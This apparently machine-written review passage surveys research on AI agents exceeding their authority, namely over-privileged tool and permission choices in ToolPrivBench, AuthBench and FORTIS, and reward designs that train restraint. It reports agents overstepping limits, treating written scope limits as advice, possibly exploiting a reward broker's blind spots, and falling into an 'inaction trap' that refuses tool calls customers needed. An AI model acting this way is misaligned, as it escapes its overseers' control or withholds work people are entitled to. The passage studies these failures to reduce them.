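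Prompts had a modest effect. Yang and colleagues told models to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before escalating. This reduced over-privileged choices, but worked less well once tools had failed. Tu and Tu ran the same benchmark on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, and a similar prompt lowered the rate of such choices from 45.2% to 41.2%.

Yang and colleagues had more success with training. They first fine-tuned models on about 2,000 examples of restrained tool use, then applied reinforcement learning with these rewards:

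| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completes the task with standard tools only | 1 |
| Uses a powerful tool after trying all the standard ones | 0.3 |
| Neither succeeds nor uses a powerful tool too early | 0.1 |
| Uses a powerful tool too early | -1 |

Training also included a small adjustment for length and efficiency, and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 that used the fine-tuned model as the reference policy. That model had already learned to prefer standard tools, so the penalty helped preserve this restraint as well as slowing change.

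After training, the over-privileged rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The rate was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for a version of that model that reasons before acting. General abilities changed little, although Qwen3-4B lost about 3 points on a test of tool selection.

These results probably overstate how well the remedy would work elsewhere. The training environment used the same pattern of failures as the benchmark, so a model could learn that the second call always succeeds, which isn't true of real services. The standard tools were also always sufficient, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained models would still escalate when a task required it.

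### Judging what access a task needs

The tools in ToolPrivBench were already sorted into standard and powerful ones. In AuthBench, introduced in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan and colleagues, 2026), the model must decide which permissions to grant. It reads an instruction, looks at a terminal environment and specifies which files an agent should be able to read, write or execute. The benchmark has 120 tasks with human-reviewed permission labels, and programs test whether the task is still possible and whether an attack would succeed.

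According to Tu and Tu's summary, frontier models on AuthBench withheld access that a task required and also granted sensitive access that it didn't. Making a model more cautious overall would reduce the unnecessary grants, but it might also make the model withhold required access more often.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as agents on email, online shopping and file management. The agents worked through *skills*, written guides to a type of task that include its permitted scope and suggested tools. In 600 queries, the model had to choose the least powerful skill that could do the job. In another 1,543, it was given a skill and had to choose tools within that skill's scope. The models could see descriptions of the skills and tools but not their privilege levels.

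Failure rates ranged from 35.5% to 52.7% for choosing skills and from 45.2% to 66.6% for choosing tools. The wording of the request made a large difference.

| Type of query | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Skill choice, clear request | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Skill choice, wording suggests a wider scope | 75.3% | 87.3% |
| Tool choice, clear request | 4.5% | 50.9% |
| Tool choice, a broader tool takes less effort | 75.0% | 97.8% |
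| Tool choice, request close to the skill's limit | 71.1% | 96.0% |

The models could see the skill's full instructions, including its limits, when they chose tools. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice and that developers should enforce them outside the model.

The scoring makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because it counts a selection as over-privileged if it contains any tool outside one reference set, even a harmless extra. Choosing too few tools doesn't count as a failure, which weakens Li and colleagues' claim that models almost always err towards more access. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the reference set on 26.1% of tool queries and made over-privileged selections on 47.4%, so it chose too few tools on the remaining 26.5%. The models also only named tools and never ran them.

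*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agent software and model on requests that left out important details. The agents crossed at least one boundary in between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs. They mostly acted on a guess, and signs that an action could do widespread damage made them only slightly less willing to take it.

### Training an agent to use less authority

Tu and Tu tried to train restraint directly. Their agents used a terminal and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to call outside services. A program called a broker, hidden from the agent, gives each action six scores between 0 and 1, together called its *authority vector*. The scores measure how far the action changes data, runs code, reaches outside the environment, reads sensitive information, has broad effects and leaves lasting changes. The broker estimates each score from the proposed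 action, measures it again from what the action did, such as which files changed, and keeps the higher of the two. An attempt that the environment blocks therefore still counts, and so does a harmless-looking command with harmful effects.

For a whole trajectory $\tau$, the broker keeps the highest score that any action reached in each dimension, $z_\tau$. Every task $x$ has a *sufficient-authority envelope*, $z_{\text{req}}(x)$, which sets out how much authority is enough to complete it. The excess is

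$$\Delta(\tau,x)=\max\left(z_\tau-z_{\text{req}}(x),\ 0\right)$$

with the maximum taken separately in each dimension. One of Tu and Tu's examples is a task to read a bug report and suggest a fix. The agent only needs to read, so editing the code goes too far. With made-up scores, the calculation could look like this:

| | Write | Execute | External | Secret | Scope | Persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
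| Envelope | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Reading the report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Editing the code | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Excess | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the task had been to apply the fix, its envelope would have allowed the edit and the excess would have been zero.

Taking the highest score in each dimension loses some information. Suppose a task requires an agent to read a password and contact an outside website. An agent that sends the password to the website may reach the same maximum scores as one that uses the password properly. The six scores alone would not reveal the misuse, though Tu and Tu's other checks on the final state might.

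The reward for a trajectory is

$$R=0.6\,S+0.2\,(E-P)+0.1\,H-0.75\,B-0.12\,F_r-0.05\,(U+F_u)$$

$S$ is task success and $E$ is whether the agent gathered enough evidence for its answer. $P$ penalises excess authority, with additions for reading secrets and for excess at individual steps. $U$ penalises long or repetitive behaviour, and $H$ rewards handing a task to a person when that is correct. $B$ is the severity of blocked actions, $F_u$ marks malformed or unsupported actions, and $F_r$ marks forbidden reads. Programs calculate every term, so there is no learned reward model to exploit.

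The weights determine when an agent still gains by overreaching. Raising the chance of success by $d$ adds $0.6d$ to the expected reward, while excess authority that the environment doesn't block subtracts $0.2P$. If the other terms stay the same, overreaching increases the expected reward whenever $d$ exceeds $P/3$. With $P=1$, an agent that succeeds by overreaching gets 0.60, compared with 0.20 for one that gathers the evidence, stays within its limits and fails. The penalty for blocked actions is a stronger deterrent, because a severity of 1 subtracts 0.75 and nearly cancels the 0.80 for a fully successful attempt.

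Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks with a variant of GRPO, sampling eight trajectories per task. They used neither a KL term nor supervised fine-tuning, so nothing in the objective kept the policy near the original model. Its accuracy on MetaTool, a separate test of tool selection, nevertheless rose from 81.9% to 83.6%.

They then tested it on 500 held-out tasks, with 2,896 attempts in total. An attempt counts as a *safe success* if the agent completes the task with enough evidence, leaves everything in the required state and doesn't exceed its authority.

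| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 64.36% | 98.48% |
| Success with excess authority | 4.56% | 0.79% |
| All successes | 68.92% | 99.27% |

About 30 of the 34 points gained in safe success came from completing more tasks. The share of successful attempts with excess authority also fell, from 6.6% to 0.8%. But Tu and Tu didn't train a comparison model without the privilege penalty, so it is unclear how much of that drop the penalty caused. Learning to do the tasks properly may itself make a model overreach less.

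The headline figures also come from the best of three training runs, which Tu and Tu chose using a 206-task subset of the full test. On that subset, safe success was 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3% in the three runs, compared with 61.7% before training. The average of 90% is a better guide to what another run would achieve. The two weaker runs sometimes produced malformed tool calls, which some supervised fine-tuning might prevent.

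### Does the restraint carry over?

Some held-out tasks came from families absent from training. The trained model succeeded safely in all 1,020 attempts at these, compared with 689 for the original model. However, these tasks used the same broker and conventions as the training tasks. Most tasks were also synthetic, and coding agents wrote much of the material under human supervision.

Training helped less on tests from other researchers. On ToolPrivBench with its default prompt, the over-privileged rate was 45.2% before training and 45.0% after. Training helped more when the prompt explicitly asked for restraint, with a rate of 41.2% for the original model and 37.9% for the trained one. On the FORTIS tool-choice queries that both models answered in a readable form, the rate fell from 43.3% to 40.7%.

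Tu and Tu responded by training for another 400 steps, half of them on new tasks in the style of ToolPrivBench. The default-prompt rate fell from 45.0% to 38.1%, and the rate with the explicit prompt fell to 26.7%. They regard this as evidence that the framework generalises, and it does show that the same scoring method can work on other kinds of task. But the model improved only after training on tasks like those in the test, so developers probably can't expect restraint trained in one environment to appear in another.

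### Penalising bad steps while rewarding the outcome

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) attaches penalties to individual actions instead of scoring the trajectory as a whole. Fixed rules check each action. Destructively deleting files, for example, receives a penalty, and completing a required check receives a small credit. A separate reward depends on whether the task succeeds.

The penalties also help GRPO learn when all attempts at a task fail or all succeed. The outcome reward is then the same for every attempt, but the penalties can still give a destructive attempt a lower total reward than a careful one.

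Li and Shi tested the method on real terminal tasks with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Violations averaged 0.66 per attempt with the penalties and 3.71 with outcome rewards alone. The penalised model also took about 13 productive actions per attempt, compared with 4 for the other model, so it didn't avoid violations simply by doing less. This comparison isolates the effect of the extra signals better than Tu and Tu's does. But both models completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so it doesn't show what happens when a model is good enough to benefit from a shortcut.

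The outcome reward is essential. When Li and Shi penalised errors in mathematical proofs and gave no reward for success, all three training runs collapsed. An agent can avoid every error by attempting nothing, which they call the *inaction trap*. Poorly chosen rules can have a similar effect even with an outcome reward. On airline customer-service tasks, a general rule about confirming before acting led the model to avoid risky tool calls, including those the customer needed.

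### A privilege penalty is also a reward

A penalty for excess authority gives developers another score to optimise, and that score can be wrong. The penalty misses overreach if a task's envelope is too generous, and discourages necessary steps if the envelope is too strict. Tu and Tu acknowledge that their envelopes and weights involve human judgements that may be mistaken, and that they chose the weights by hand without testing major alternatives.

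A task may not have a single correct set of permissions. For example, one permission might let an agent read every mailbox, while another lets it read and change just one. Either might be enough for the task, and neither is narrower than the other in every respect. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish, and found more than one least-privilege answer for 3.2% of Google tasks and 29.8–33.3% of tasks using Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its online services.

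Ranking permissions on a scale often hides this problem. Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to one permission that reaches 11 endpoints (separate operations a program can call) and another that reaches 355. A penalty based on this scale would be the same for both, so an agent could learn to use the broader one during training.

Tu and Tu's evaluation has the same weakness as judging a policy with the reward model that trained it. The broker and envelopes that supplied the training reward also determined which test attempts counted as excessive. If the broker underrates some kind of action, the model can learn to take such actions, and the 0.79% figure won't include them. The much smaller gains on ToolPrivBench and FORTIS are a reason to rely on independent tests. They don't prove that the model exploited the broker's errors, because the unfamiliar tasks could also explain the smaller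 gains.

Replacing the fixed rules with a learned judge gives worse results. In one of Li and Shi's experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter model judged its own compliance. It flagged every violation, and only about 6% of its flags were false. But training on its judgements left 0.94 violations per attempt, compared with 0.38 for fixed rules, and the resulting models completed no tasks. The fixed rules were also unreliable, as task success averaged 33% and varied greatly between the three runs. On the airline tasks, a model's criticism of its own work predicted failures much better than fixed rules did, but training on that criticism reduced the reward to zero. A judge that is useful for reviewing finished work can therefore be a poor source of rewards.

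Tu and Tu recommend training in addition to permission gates. The benefit of combining them depends on whether they miss the same cases. Suppose an agent overreaches on 5% of tasks and a gate misses 17% of those cases, so 0.85% get through. If training cuts overreach to 1% and the gate's miss rate stays the same, only 0.17% get through. But if training removes only the cases the gate would have caught, overreach falls to 0.85% and all of it still gets through. A gate is less likely to miss the same cases as training if it relies on different evidence from the training penalty.
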